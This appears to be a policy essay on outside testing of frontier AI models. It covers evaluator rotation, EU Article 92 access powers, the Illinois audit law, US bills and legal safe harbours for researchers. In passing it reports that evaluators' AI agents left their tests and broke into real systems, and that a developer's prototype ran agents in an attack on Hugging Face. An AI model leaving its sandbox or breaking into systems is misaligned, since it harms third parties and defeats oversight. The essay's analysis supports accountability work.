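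Rotation addresses the familiarity that builds up when evaluators stay with one company. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators who work with a single company to move on after a set period, and compare this with the UK rule that listed companies must change audit firms after 20 years at most. That limit is far too long for AI, where the evaluator METR has been a separate organisation only since 2023.

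Shorter waiting periods would still keep scarce experts out of embedded work for much of the time. If evaluators spent two years inside one developer and then had to wait a year before entering a rival, to protect trade secrets, they would be unavailable for a third of the time, and the field would need 50% more people to fill every post. In October, developers were discussing a ban on working inside two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which could make the shortage worse. If the ban applied to whole organisations, a small evaluator might have only one developer to work with, and would be even more reluctant to offend it.

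Rotating individuals is less disruptive than rotating organisations. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four experienced colleagues would always remain to teach the newcomers. METR itself would still want to be invited back, so every few years a different organisation should repeat part of its work.

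## Should the law require access and protection?

Nearly every arrangement for outside testing so far depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic could stop hosting METR, and a company that has promised not to sue researchers could withdraw the promise. Legislators could instead give the government a right to examine models, require developers to bring in outside evaluators, or protect researchers who test models without an invitation.

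Lawmakers have done much more about government access and hired evaluators than about uninvited researchers. The table shows how the main rules and proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Government access | Outside evaluators | Uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | Up to everything employees can reach | The Commission can appoint its own | No protection |
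| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Documents | Required, with exceptions | Protection only for those a company admits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Documents | Annual audit required | No protection |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Documents | No audit required | No protection |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Companies promise to hire an auditor | No protection |
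| Paris Call | Voluntary | None reported | Promised "where appropriate" | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Power to block dangerous models | Required | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval needed before release | Required | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government does the testing | None reported |

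### What governments can demand to see

The European Union has the strongest legal power to demand access now in force. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if documents haven't settled whether the developer complies, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the procedure. The Commission issues a decision that lists the access it wants and sets a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation, which should rule out the tight query limits that have hampered some invited evaluators. The Commission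 can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. But the developer then can't help spot a stolen login or an agent that has left the test, as AISI's agents did in July, so the Commission would have to do all of that monitoring itself.

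The Commission chooses the experts, through a public call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it. A developer can object that an expert isn't independent or competent. In judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, points out that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. But he would let people come straight from AI developers until August 2028, because few others have the skills. The final version requires experts to declare their interests, which the March draft he was commenting on did not.

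Article 92 may not cover models that a company never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission might therefore have had no power under Article 92 to evaluate OpenAI's internal prototype, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The public may not learn much from these evaluations either. Uuk complained that the draft didn't provide for publishing results or give independent researchers a way to submit evidence. The final regulation includes detailed protections for business secrets. If a case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, the Commission must hear from that company before closing the case, but the regulation gives researchers no similar right.

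In the United States, the government tests models by agreement. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had arrangements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A later executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommend for even their most basic level of access. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the testing is.

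### Requiring developers to bring in evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the main European source of work for outside evaluators. Companies that sign must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The Code exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and companies that have made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. Companies could use the second exemption often while evaluators are scarce. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

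Illinois has the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. It applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. They must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

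The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. It is less clear whether Accenture's work helping customers adopt Claude counts as a financial interest in Anthropic, although that conflict seems more serious than a small shareholding.

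The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but normally has to describe what it removed and why. These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood had when they reported on OpenAI's monitoring, because they could not disclose the redactions on their own. The state also receives a redacted copy, so its officials may have no more evidence than the public.

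The biggest weakness of the Illinois audit is that it checks compliance with the Act, which largely means whether the developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that promises little will find it easy to pass. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess such risks, but the Act sets no minimum amount of testing, and an auditor could approve a company without running its model. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins (2026) put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading companies the share is far smaller.

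Still, Illinois went further than other states. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an audit. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had great influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's legislators also left out the safe harbour for researchers that the state's expert report had recommended.

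### Promises made in Washington and Paris

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 should produce audits sooner than Illinois can. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time might therefore have to start work a month before those standards exist.

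NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree the standards with its competitors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that missed the December deadline would be embarrassed without having broken any law.

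The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

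### What Congress is considering

Three proposals in the US Congress would replace voluntary promises with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July. Under that version, a Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess AI companies (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, still relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would also have brought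 the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so the Illinois audit would remain.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would leave testing to independent organisations, so developers might still be able to pick the most lenient one.

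The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by two Democrats and a Republican, avoids that problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could examine a prototype that Article 92 might miss. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but worry that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

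The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help companies in Hugging Face's position. But if the rule applied when an evaluator's test went wrong, it would discourage developers from lending out unrestricted models, unless Congress divided liability according to what each party controlled.

It is hard to predict whether any of this will pass. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Bills that don't pass before the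 new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Hashim and colleagues mention no protection for uninvited researchers in any of the three proposals. All three are mainly about catastrophic risks and licensed or employed organisations. A journalist who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

### The nearest thing to a safe harbour in Europe

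The EU Code of Practice contains a safe harbour in its measures on monitoring a model after release. Companies that sign the code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find.

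The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 draft by Longpre and colleagues. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is a firmer deadline than most researchers get from developers.

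However, the company selects the evaluators under criteria that it publishes, and the promise seems to protect only those it has admitted, which leaves out the uninvited good-faith researchers who most need protection. The Code's safety chapter is also about "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of control, so Reid Southen, who showed that Midjourney copied film frames, would probably have been turned down and had no more protection than before.

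The Illinois bill offers even less. Members of the public will be able to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most such incidents involve actual harm, so a newly discovered jailbreak would rarely qualify. The bill's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of such incidents, and only when they report to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues. An OpenAI employee dismissed for a frank message to an outside evaluator such as METR could not rely on these protections.

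### The case for a statutory safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that Congress should pass a law to protect researchers. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them. Some supported the idea, but company lawyers are reluctant to offer protection that the law doesn't require. A company that volunteers may also draw more scrutiny than its competitors. A statute would bind even the companies that would never have volunteered.

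A legal requirement would also last longer than a company's promise, which can change with its managers or owner. Twitter gave academics free access to its data for years. After Elon Musk bought the company, it ended that access and, under its new name X, sued a group that studied hate speech on the platform. A researcher planning a two-year study needs to know that the protection will still exist when she publishes.

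A statute could also remove risks that a developer can't. It could give researchers a defence against prosecution, as British ministers are considering for computer security, and limit legal claims by people other than the developer. A court would decide whether the researcher had acted in good faith, a judgement that companies can now reserve for themselves.

Klyman and colleagues suggested extending an existing bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to protect AI research. The bill would create a safe harbour for research on social media, but they thought its wording probably excluded the main AI services. Extending it would be simpler than writing a new law. However, social media research mostly involves collecting posts, so the bill would need additions to cover researchers who deliberately make a model misbehave.

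### The case against

A statute can become outdated before Congress amends it. A definition of research written in June 2024, when Klyman and colleagues made their proposal, might have covered chatbots but not today's AI agents. The copyright exemption for security research is already a poor fit for hosted models.

Legislators could reduce this problem by defining good faith through conduct, such as taking precautions and reporting flaws, and letting an agency update the examples. But an agency that can widen the protection can usually narrow it too, so the core of the definition should stay in the statute.

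Attackers might also claim to be researchers. This matters more for a statute than for a company's promise, because a statutory defence could defeat a criminal charge. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" and that a safe harbour protects only research done under strict rules. The first claim is too strong, because in the summer of 2026 even invited evaluators' agents broke into real systems. The second is more convincing, but it depends on who bears the burden of proof. Few attackers will succeed if defendants must show that they took precautions, kept records and reported the flaw promptly, but many more might if prosecutors must prove the absence of good faith.

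The law should restrict account bans less tightly than lawsuits, because a developer has to be able to cut off a suspected attacker without waiting for a court. It could still require developers to offer the appeals process that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The remaining objection is that legal duties make companies more guarded. In Illinois, a critical audit could help the attorney general seek a penalty, so a developer's lawyers may want to sit in on interviews and check every answer. Companies that now offer evaluators more than any law requires might also cut back to the legal minimum. No evidence from AI yet shows how large this effect would be, because the Illinois audits haven't started.

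This is a serious objection to compulsory audits, because an auditor depends on staff who are willing to talk. It has little force against a safe harbour, because an uninvited researcher learns from the model's answers, and protecting the researcher from lawsuits doesn't make those answers less informative. On balance, the case for a statute seems strong for protection from lawsuits and prosecution, and somewhat weaker for protection of accounts, where any benefit would depend on the details of the appeal.

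### Making promises a condition of public money

Governments could also get developers to make these promises by refusing to buy from those that don't. Klyman and colleagues drafted a modest version of this approach. Congress had already told the US Defense Department to set up a bug bounty for the AI models it was integrating into its operations, but the programme covered only security flaws. Their draft would extend it to unsafe behaviour by the models and have the Secretary of Defense ensure, "as may be appropriate", that new contracts allowed for participation in the programme.

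Those four words would let the department skip the requirement whenever a supplier objected. The draft also covers only models that the department uses. A broader condition would require any developer that sells AI to the government to publish a legal and technical safe harbour for its ordinary products and keep it in place throughout the contract.

Making access and protection a condition of government contracts would be quicker than passing a statute and easier to revise, since an agency can change its standard terms when contracts come up for renewal. A company would also remain free to keep its old policy and give up the sales. But the condition would not reach a developer that doesn't want government work, or bind prosecutors or third parties. A new administration could drop it. An agency that relied on one company's model might also be unwilling to enforce it, because cancelling the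 contract would hurt the agency as much as the supplier.

Researchers normally can't enforce a contract between an agency and a developer. The condition should therefore require the developer to make its promise publicly and directly to researchers, so that they can rely on it in court.

The government could also use research funding to secure protection for researchers. When developers donate credits to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, it could require a safe harbour for the studies those credits fund. Some developers might then donate less, so the programme could start with a promise not to sue researchers who use the credits, which would place almost no burden on developers.
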